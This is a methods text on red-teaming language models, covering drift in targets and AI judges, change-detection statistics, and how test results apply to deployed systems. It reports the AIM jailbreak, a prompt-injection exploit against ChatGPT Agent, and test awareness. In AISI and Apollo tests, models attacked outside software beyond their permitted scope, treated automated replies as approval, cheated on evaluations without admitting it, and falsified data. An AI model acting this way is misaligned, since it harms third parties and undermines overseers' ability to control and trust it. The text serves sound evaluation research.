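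For a red-teaming study, the refusals matter most. A target that starts refusing more requests will have a lower attack success rate (ASR), and a researcher comparing June's result with August's might wrongly credit a new safeguard. Huang's main dataset has a related weakness, because Sonnet 4.6's answers at maximum effort date from about two weeks after its answers at the other settings, during the period of the change. Differences between settings may therefore be partly due to the dates. Testing all the targets and settings on the same days, in mixed order, avoids this problem.

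Not every model changed this much. Huang sent identical prompts to three other models at intervals of three days to four weeks, at a temperature of 1. The answers matched 97.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Although 755 of Luna's 5,251 answers changed, its average position on the dilemmas barely moved, which suggests ordinary randomness rather than a new version. Reliably telling randomness from a version change takes fixed test items and a statistical test.

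### Models that researchers can keep

Anyone can download a model with open weights, so a researcher who keeps the files can run the same version years later. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the model, store a copy, and report the hardware and software they used. The hardware and software matter because the same weights can give different answers on different machines or at a different numerical precision.

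Renting an open model from a hosting company gives up much of this advantage. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* announced that on May 1 the company would stop offering two of OpenAI's open models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and that requests using the old names would fail. Customers could still download the weights, but running them elsewhere means different software and perhaps a different precision.

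An open-weight judge is a strong option because researchers can keep it fixed, use it to score new targets for years, and let other teams check its verdicts. But a fixed judge keeps its weaknesses, such as the HarmBench classifier's trouble with harmful responses written as stories. A closed judge may be more accurate, but once the provider retires it, its measured error rates are useless for new responses. If the budget allows, researchers can use the more accurate closed judge for the main result and also score every response with an open one. If a later study gets a different ASR from the closed judge, researchers can use the open judge's verdicts to help work out whether the targets or the closed judge changed.

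Testers often cannot choose an open model as the target. Someone who wants to know whether customers can misuse a commercial chatbot has to attack that chatbot, because testing an open model would measure something else. Michaelov and colleagues object that nobody can tell which part of a closed system produced a given behaviour. This is a serious problem for research into why a model refuses, but less so for red-teaming a product, because the target includes the filters and hidden instructions, and the tester mainly needs to know whether the whole system gave harmful help.

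They also accept closed models for what they call an existence proof, which needs only one example. A saved jailbreak still counts after the provider has withdrawn the model. An attack success rate describes the system's behavior more broadly, so knowing which version the researchers tested matters much more.

### The record for each call

Because nobody outside the company can completely freeze a closed model, researchers should record enough about each call to investigate a change later. Every call to the target or the judge needs its own entry, so the invented study's 500 responses and 500 verdicts would produce 1,000 entries.

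| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The model name requested and the version string returned. For open weights, also a checksum, which is a short code computed from the file that shows whether it has changed |
| Date | Date and time of the call, with the time zone |
| Endpoint | Provider, web address and region, the account's access tier, and the client program with its version |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning effort and everything else sent, with a note of anything left at its default |
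| Prompts | The complete text sent, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, with the request and attempt numbers |
| Filter state | Which filters the tester turned on or off, and any report that a filter blocked the request or the answer |
| Raw response | The full text before any cleaning, the reason it stopped, token counts and error messages |
| Verdict | The judge's full output, the label taken from it, and the number of the response it scored |

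Client programs can add text that the tester never sees. Huang intercepted the requests sent by several command-line programs and found that the one for Claude added 136 characters of system instructions and a 369-character reminder about its environment, even with its additions reduced to the minimum. OpenAI's Codex added roughly 1,072 tokens describing four tools. The prompt in a researcher's script may therefore be only part of what the model received.

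Token counts can reveal that a model has changed even when the model name stays the same. In August, Sonnet 4.6 produced the same number of output tokens with low-effort reasoning as with no reasoning, a clear sign that it had stopped reasoning at the low-effort setting. Token counts also show whether a model followed the requested setting. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it used a median of seven.

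The judge's full output matters because a script can count a missing verdict as harmless. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, Gemini, acting as the judge, gave no readable verdict in about 24% of cases because it reached its 4,096-token limit first. Ayyagari attributes this to repetitive output at an unusually low reasoning setting, and almost eliminated the problem by requiring a fixed output format. If the same share of verdicts were missing at random in the study of target A, and the script counted them as harmless, a measured ASR of 30% would fall to about 23%.

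Some of the saved responses will contain dangerous instructions, so the researchers need to restrict access to the full record even if they publish parts of it. Keeping the record preserves the human labels, which are the most expensive part of the work. The labels on the 200 calibration responses remain valid after the provider retires the judge, because they describe the responses and not the judge. The researchers can score those 200 responses and the original 500 with a new judge, calculate its TPR and FPR, and correct the new ASR without labelling anything again.

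## Detecting drift and finding its source

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its March release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including a small red-teaming test. They wrote 100 questions that the models should not answer directly and sent each one once on its own and once with AIM, a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. They labelled every response by hand, so no change in an AI judge could have affected the results. The table shows how often the models answered.

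| Model | Plain, March | Plain, June | With AIM, March | With AIM, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's rate fell 47 points under AIM, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the fall was not due to chance. GPT-3.5's rates changed by six and four points on 100 questions, which chance could explain.

The paper became better known for its finding that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. In a reply called *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but neither version could reliably tell prime numbers from composite ones.

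Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, about what guessing would give. The March version must have recognised many of these composites. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites were harder because they excluded numbers with a factor below 30. But the June version had stopped writing out its working when asked to, so it might have done better with a different prompt.

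Jailbreak results have the same ambiguity. AIM was the most popular entry in a public collection of jailbreaks, and OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 against that text. AIM's success rate fell from 78% to 31%, but a reworded attack might still have worked. The fall on plain questions, from 21% to 5%, is better evidence that GPT-4 had become more likely to refuse in general.

A model's answers can also change while its total score stays about the same. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between the March and June versions, but 27.9% of its answers were different. Some answers change at random even when the version stays the same, so Chen and colleagues measured this variation by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion-poll questions. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version,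 whereas 27% of the answers changed from March to June.

### Longer series

A series of tests can show when a model changed, which a comparison of two dates cannot. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and found that they moved in steps, between March and April and again between June and July. This pattern fits occasional updates better than gradual change.

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeated the same test on four GPT models over 18 months, asking them to predict a material's band gap, which helps determine how well it conducts electricity. The largest departure from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The researchers trace GPT-4o's figure to an endpoint change on November 20, 2024, which shifted its results within a day. They call the update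 undocumented but cite OpenAI for it, so users may have been able to learn of it. The smaller figures are weaker evidence of updates because each is the largest deviation in its series and may partly reflect ordinary randomness.

Band gaps have reference values, so any change in the error had to come from the model or the software around it. When an AI judge scores the responses, changes in the judge can also change the score.

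### Rescoring stored responses

Suppose researchers send 500 requests to target A in spring and get an ASR of 22%. They repeat the same requests in autumn and get 31%. In the meantime, the judge's provider has released a new version of the judge, and A may have changed too.

If the researchers saved the spring responses, they can have the new judge score them. It flags 28% of them. The responses are the same as before, so the rise from 22% to 28% must come from the judge. The remaining rise, from 28% to 31%, comes from the target, because the new judge scored both sets of responses.

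If the old judge still runs, it should score the autumn responses too, as a check on the split:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spring responses | 22% | 28% |
| Autumn responses | 25% | 31% |

In this table, the judge accounts for six points and the target for three, whichever row or column is used. If the old judge had flagged only 21% of the autumn responses, the change could not be split this way, because A would appear slightly easier to attack under the new judge but slightly harder under the old one. One possible reason is that A now words its refusals in a way that only the new judge misclassifies as help. People would then have to label a sample of the autumn responses to determine which judge was right.

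The two splits can also differ slightly because the same true change produces a larger change in ASR when the judge has a higher J. To compare true rates, researchers should correct each run with the error rates of the judge that scored it.

Each step compares pairs of verdicts, either on the same response or on two responses to the same request. The margin of error therefore depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. If b verdicts out of n changed from harmless to harmful and c changed the other way, the difference is:

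**(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

Suppose the new judge adds 40 flags to the spring responses and removes 10. The judge's contribution is then 6 points, plus or minus 2.7. Collecting new responses usually changes more verdicts than rescoring old ones, which makes the target's contribution less certain. If 60 requests succeed only in autumn and 45 only in spring, the target's contribution is 3 points, plus or minus 4. The researchers can be confident that the judge changed, but A may not have changed at all.

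Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends measuring this background noise by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. In tests on two small open models, most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers and little from the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

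Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison, provided that the biases stay the same and the change does not fall entirely within the judge's blind spots. This is broadly right about the direction of a change, but a weak judge will still understate its size. The biases can change even if the judge version does not, for instance when the target model starts answering in a new style.

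### Anchor sets and repeated looks

Rescoring works well for comparing two finished runs. A team that tests continuously needs to notice a change in the judge during testing, and an anchor set can help. An anchor set is a fixed set of responses with fixed human labels, which the judge rescores at intervals. A change in the target cannot affect these responses, so if the judge's verdicts on them shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. The 200 labelled responses from A could serve as anchors.

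It is harder to decide how large a shift should raise the alarm. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the team runs it once, but a team that reruns it after every new verdict has many chances to be wrong. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, avoids this problem with a test that works like a series of bets. A simplified version for A's 100 harmless anchors would run as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor. It flags 12 of the 100.
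2. During monitoring, every fifth item the judge scores is an anchor drawn at random. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge will flag more than 12% of the anchors. Each flag multiplies the stake by 1.88, and each anchor that the judge passes as harmless multiplies it by 0.88.
3. If the judge has not changed, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 1.88 + 0.88 × 0.88, which is exactly 1, so the team can expect no profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the team continues and however often it looks.
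4. The alarm therefore sounds when the stake reaches 20. If the judge's FPR has risen to 22%, the average multiplier is 1.10, and reaching 20 takes about 80 anchors on average.

The multipliers come from a simple formula:

**multiplier = 1 + λ × (verdict − 0.12)**

The verdict is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which is 1 in this example. Li's method keeps adjusting λ, using only past results. It also bets on the gap between the judge's score and the human score, which allows graded scores. It runs separate bets on whether the judge has become harsher and whether it has become more lenient. The alarm threshold has to rise in proportion to the number of bets running at once.

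A red-teaming study should run separate betting tests on harmful and harmless anchors. If the judge began to miss more harmful responses and flag more harmless ones, the two changes could cancel out in a gap averaged over both sets.

To decide whether the judge or the target is responsible, Li also runs a betting test on the scores of new responses. If only this test raises an alarm, the method attributes the drift to the target. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other test, the method attributes the drift to the judge. The method waits because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new responses, and the test on those scores may detect the change before the anchor test does.

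When both the judge and the target have changed, the method still attributes the drift to the judge, because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the target. The team would then have to rescore stored responses to find out whether the target had changed too.

### How well Li's method worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets, neither of which contains attacks. One has human ratings of assistants' answers for qualities such as helpfulness, and the other has ratings of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with the judge changed after item 300. In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter scoring prompt. The changes in the judge's behaviour were real, but Li made them deliberately rather than catching a provider making them. The results below use 200 anchors, with one scored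 every five items, and a waiting period of 300 items for the prompt change.

| | Helpfulness ratings | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Prompt changes correctly attributed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms from Li's test when nothing changed | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms from repeated z-tests when nothing changed | 75% | 67% |

The z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, was repeated at the 5% level on recent anchors after each new one, which Li calls common industry practice. An alarm from this procedure is almost meaningless, since three out of four unchanged judges in the first dataset triggered one.

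The method needed many anchors to detect all 60 version changes. With 50 anchors and one scored every 20 items, it detected only 4. Even with 200 anchors, the median delay was 498 items on the helpfulness ratings, so a study with 500 responses might end before the alarm. For a study that short, scoring the whole anchor set immediately before and after the main run is better.

The prompt change is the better test of attribution. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more lenient scores overall, and Li's second test checked only for falling scores, so there was little risk that the method would wrongly identify the system as the source. The stricter prompt lowered the scores, and the method wrongly identified the system as the source in 10 of 120 runs on the helpfulness ratings. In half of those 120 runs, answer quality had also dropped, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too.

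The false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher in live use. Li took the unchanged judge's scores from a stored set, but a live judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same text. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would give a more accurate baseline.

### Comparing samples of outputs

Anchors cannot reveal a change in the target, because the target generates new responses each time. Researchers can compare two samples of its responses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same source.

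In their main setup, they collect about ten completions for each of 25 prompts, which ask the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They count the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token or character, and use the average count as a measure of similarity:

**Distance = similarity within the old sample + similarity within the new sample − 2 × similarity between the samples**

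If the model hasn't changed, completions from different samples resemble each other as much as completions from the same sample, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, one can pool the completions, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance for each split.

With ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) and watermarking. The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the published weights. Those audits compared each endpoint with a copy of the model, but the test can instead use an earlier sample from the same endpoint. Auditors can therefore use the method on closed models if someone collected a sample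 before the change.

If the target is an open model, researchers can compare the endpoint directly with a local copy of the weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one completion from the endpoint and about 100 from the local copy, then checks where the endpoint's completion ranks among them under the copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

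The prompts in these tests can be harmless, which avoids the account suspensions that repeated harmful requests can cause. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on computer code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. But if a provider adds a safety filter that acts only on harmful requests, harmless prompts will not detect it, so researchers should include some of the study's own requests in the sample.

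### Tracking token probabilities

Comparing whole completions is too expensive to repeat every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead use the log probabilities that some endpoints return for the most likely next tokens. They send the letter "x", request one token and record these values. The values vary slightly between identical calls, so the test repeats the call, averages the results for each token and compares the averages from two dates.

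To compare methods, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, for example by fine-tuning them briefly or deleting a few weights. The table shows each method's AUROC for telling altered models from originals (0.5 is chance) and the yearly cost of running it hourly at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
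| Samples of completions, as in *Model Equality Testing* | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Comparing completions did worst here partly because many of the alterations were tiny. The method is still useful because it works on any endpoint, whereas only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned token probabilities.

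The team also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. Adding up the monitoring time across endpoints, it found nine likely changes in about four years at the hosting company Fireworks and 11 in 13 years at Chutes, another host. If changes at Fireworks came at random at that rate, a month-long study using one endpoint there would have about a one in six chance of encountering a change.

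Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a similarly cheap method, called B3IT, that needs only the output text. It relies on prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature T, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is:

**e^(difference in their scores / T)**

When two tokens' scores tie exactly, each token appears in half the replies. At a temperature of 0.01, an update that moves the scores apart by just 0.05 makes one token about 148 times as likely as the other, so it appears over 99% of the time. To find prompts whose top tokens are tied or nearly tied, the researchers send random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. Later, they resend these prompts and check whether the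 mixture of answers has changed. They tried the method on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers.

These tests are so sensitive that an alarm is weak evidence of a change in safety. New hardware or a software update can trigger one without noticeably altering the ASR. The tests can also miss real faults. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If a fault affected 16% of calls at random, a sample of ten calls would include no affected calls about one time in six.

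Red-teaming researchers can usefully run these tests before, during and after their attacks to check for drift. If a test detects drift, they should resend a random sample of the requests they have already tested and see whether the success rate has changed.

### Repeating the attacks

Only rerunning the attacks can show whether a change affects the ASR. The AIM experiment had the right basic design because it sent the same questions and the same jailbreak to both versions. But with 100 questions and a success rate of around 25%, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, ignoring the pairing by question. With 500 questions, it is about 5.

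In a more recent example described by Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, so they may well have tested two different models.

A repeated test should include both the original attack text and a newly tuned version. The original text shows whether a known jailbreak still works, but the provider may have trained the model to refuse that specific text. Retuning the attack with the same method and number of attempts shows whether the method still works. If the original text's success rate drops from 30% to 5% but the retuned attack still reaches 30%, the update blocked one prompt and did not fix the underlying weakness.

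Evaluators should also compare results by category. Kaplan first tried questions on seven kinds of misbehaviour and found that fine-tuning on harmful advice clearly affected two of them but did not change the overall score.

The settings used in a repeat test also affect whether it detects drift. In the main experiment, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved indistinguishably from a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and a difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If a product lets users switch reasoning off, a repeat test with reasoning on can therefore miss a real change. Kaplan altered these small models on purpose, so the result shows that this can happen, but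 not how often providers' updates cause it.

### After a version has been retired

Once a provider retires a target model, researchers cannot send it new attacks. They can still use saved responses to check the old ASR with a better judge, relabel doubtful cases or apply a stricter criterion, but not to find out whether a jailbreak invented later would have worked or what the success rate would have been with fifty attempts instead of one. If a study saved only its verdicts, researchers cannot rescore the responses to determine whether a change in ASR came from the judge or the target.

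Retiring the judge does less damage. The researchers lose the fourth cell of the table, in which the old judge scores the new responses, but they keep the old judge's stored verdicts on the old responses. If people labelled some of those old responses, the researchers can still use the old judge's error rates to correct the old result.

The notice period before a target model is shut down is the last chance to compare it directly with its replacement. Researchers can send the same requests to both models on the same days and score all the responses with one judge, or with both the old and new judges if the judge is being retired too. They can also save a few hundred harmless completions from the old target. If another company's platform still offers a model under the retired name, researchers can compare its outputs with those completions to see whether it behaves like the model in the study.

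## From the tested model to the deployed system

Suppose the researchers have corrected A's ASR for the judge's errors, know which version of A they tested, and conclude that about 25% of their requests got specific help. A company then builds a customer-service chatbot on A and wants to know how often attackers will succeed against it. The 25% figure applies to the chatbot only if the chatbot has the same filters and system prompt as the tested model, receives similar requests, faces attackers about as skilled and persistent as the researchers, and behaves in use as A did in the test. External validity is the extent to which a result still holds when such conditions change.

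### What differs between test and use

Suppose the researchers tested A without filters, but the chatbot has a filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers. If it blocks the jailbroken answers at the same rate, the 25% success rate falls to 2.5%. But a jailbreak that makes the model answer in code or in a rare language may also get past the filter. If the filter blocks only half of those answers, the rate is 12.5%. The researchers therefore need to attack the complete system, or at least run the jailbroken answers through its filter.

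Instructions can matter as much as filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on safety tests of that model, includes office tasks with opportunities for mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of them. Its rate was 8.0% when it was given the default instructions for users' agents, which cover when to ask for approval. The same instructions lowered Astra's rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. A test without them would have overstated both Sol's error rate in use and Astra's advantage.

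The mix of attackers matters too. The rate in use is an average over the different kinds of attempt:

**Rate in use = sum of (share of attempts of each kind × success rate for that kind)**

Suppose 90% of the people who try to misuse the chatbot send a plain request and succeed 2% of the time, 8% use the tested jailbreak and succeed 25% of the time, and 2% keep trying new attacks and succeed 80% of the time. The overall success rate is then 5.4%. The study measured only the jailbreak's success rate, not the other two rates or the share of people who use each approach.

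Whether a system looks secure can depend on how long testers keep trying. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's science ministry (DSIT), testers at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next. A one-hour test would have broken the older models but probably not the newer ones, while a test of a few days would have broken both.

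### Three claims and the evidence for them

One verified case is enough to show that an attack can work. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the agent's instructions, and that the combination worked about half the time. A 5% success rate would also have been an important finding. Finding no successful case is much weaker evidence that an attack cannot work. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts on average, 500 attempts will all fail about 61% of the time.

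To show that one system is safer than another, researchers need comparable conditions, including attacks that are equally well suited to both. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts doesn't meet that condition, because attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected those models to do badly and warns that their scores don't represent real traffic. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show that Astra had not just learned to refuse one attacker's style. But the results don't show how Astra would do against attacks retuned on Astra, which a fair comparison would need to include.

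To estimate how often attacks succeed in real use, researchers need a representative sample of real attempts. A set of real conversations isn't representative if someone has picked out the difficult ones, as OpenAI did for its "Production Benchmarks". The company says that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average traffic.

Replaying ordinary work comes closer to deployment conditions. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). This is good evidence of how the two models compare on this kind of work, if the monitor's error rates are similar for both. But the tasks came from employees, not attackers, and OpenAI considers the results more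 useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it.

### The AISI test of GPT-6 Astra

On September 28, 2026, AISI published results from a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which the model was allowed to attack only listed systems. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The exercises tested whether the model would go beyond the list and carry out a supply-chain attack by tampering with outsiders' open-source software. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people involved, so nothing real was at risk.

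Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures measure how often the models did so on their own in situations designed to tempt them. They are not ASRs, because nobody was trying to make the models misbehave.

The 23-point gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be chance. Souly and colleagues don't state how many runs the percentages are based on, but they ran each of 100 scenarios five times, which suggests roughly 500 runs. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results per model, the gap's margin of error would be about 10 points.

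The figures are much weaker evidence about the product OpenAI released. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to measure the model's own behaviour. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the activity they saw, but did not measure how much. The released product also has a monitor that checks all work involving tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). With these protections on, the rate in the same scenarios could be close to zero or still substantial. The 29.2% rate is most useful for judging what could happen if the protections failed.

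It also doesn't describe ordinary hacking exercises, because the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what was likely to produce the behaviour. In the ten scenarios that had produced it most often in early testing, adding a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope cut attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Without that sentence, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs of the same scenarios. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated the reply as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of these attacks, but unattended agents may well get automated replies in real use too.

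The result also changed with the simulation. In an earlier version of the test, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After AISI made the simulation more realistic, the rate more than doubled. Greater realism may have caused the rise, but other details of the test may also have changed.

OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning effort and without cyber safeguards, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Astra therefore seems better than Sol at leaving this planted target alone, but worse at leaving outside software alone when the internet seems to be available. Neither test supports a general claim about which model is more likely to exceed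 its authority.

### Whether a successful attack gives usable help

A judge may accept an answer that would not work, so researchers need other evidence that a jailbreak gives usable help.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything, so tests of what the model knows put an upper limit on how useful a jailbreak could be. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, and it answered 56% correctly, compared with about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% for an expert at the same percentile. Both tests concern laboratory troubleshooting, so how useful a jailbroken answer is may depend on where the attacker is stuck. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology, but it says studies of people working in laboratories might change that conclusion.

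The direct test is to randomly assign people to two groups, one with the model's help and one with only ordinary sources, and compare how many in each complete a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. Such trials have to be large. If 20% would succeed without the model and 30% with it, researchers need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of people needed is probably one reason most red-teaming studies rely on the judge's verdict alone.

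When an AI agent does the whole task itself, researchers can check the outcome instead of the text. In a test that AISI published in December 2026, agents tried to take control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol never succeeded. These results are much stronger evidence of practical ability than a judged answer. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who would also have to get into a network and avoid its security team.

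A checked outcome can mislead if the agent succeeded by exploiting a fault that exists only in the test, because that success is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on real networks. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Experts can also underestimate an attack. CAISI's team at first believed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but discovered how to exploit them after further analysis.

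### Whether the target recognises the test

A model that detects a test may behave better than usual because it treats its output as graded, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences. Detecting the test can therefore raise or lower a measured rate.

Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the second-highest effort was 27.7%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

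Awareness of being tested was less common when OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% over all the tasks. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's advantage, but doesn't rule it out. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its written reasoning much better than Sol does.

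As another check on the replay, OpenAI showed a judge pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell the difference. The simulation was fairly convincing to that judge, though Astra may detect signs that the judge missed.

In AISI's test, Astra sometimes said it attacked because the target was simulated. Souly and colleagues are cautious about accepting that explanation. Astra often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it once decided that a 64-character code was fake because it miscounted the characters as 63. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation could still do real harm by attacking it.

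The researchers testing A could report results separately for the runs in which A mentions a test and the runs in which it doesn't. Suppose A mentions a test in 200 of its 500 responses, and gives harmful help in 20 of those (10%) and in 105 of the other 300 (35%). The overall rate is 25%, but the 35% may be closer to A's behaviour in use. The 35% is only a rough estimate, because the requests that look like tests may also be the ones that A would refuse anyway. A better experiment would be to rewrite the same requests to look more natural and compare the results.

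### Benchmark attacks and recorded misuse

Benchmarks tend to collect attacks that work or that are easy to produce. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set came from attacker models. For another test, the security company Gray Swan supplied 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol. Selected attacks make a demanding test, but people who misuse a product may mostly use simpler ones.

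To find out how well a benchmark matches real misuse, researchers could sort both its attacks and a provider's misuse records by subject, technique and number of attempts. Suppose half of A's 500 requests concern malware and succeed 35% of the time, and half concern fraud and succeed 15% of the time. If the provider's records are 20% malware and 80% fraud, reweighting the results to match lowers the overall success rate from 25% to 19%.

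Those records are also biased, because they contain only the misuse that the provider detected. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If the provider detects 60% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, its records show 540 failures and 20 successes, a success rate of 3.6% instead of the true 10%. An unbiased estimate would require people to review a random sample of all conversations, including those that no filter flagged. Usually only the provider can do this, and the sample would have to be very large because misuse is rare.

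Designing tests around known incidents is more practical. AISI based its Astra scenarios on cases in which AI agents had attacked outsiders during security tests, including one of AISI's own tests. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could work more like human attackers, and OpenAI says nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it.

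The incident shows that the behaviour in the simulation also happens on real networks. It is poor evidence of how often the behaviour happens when customers use the models, because the incident also occurred in a test, and the figure of ten runs in 122 (8%) combines several models.

### Why artificial tests are still worth running

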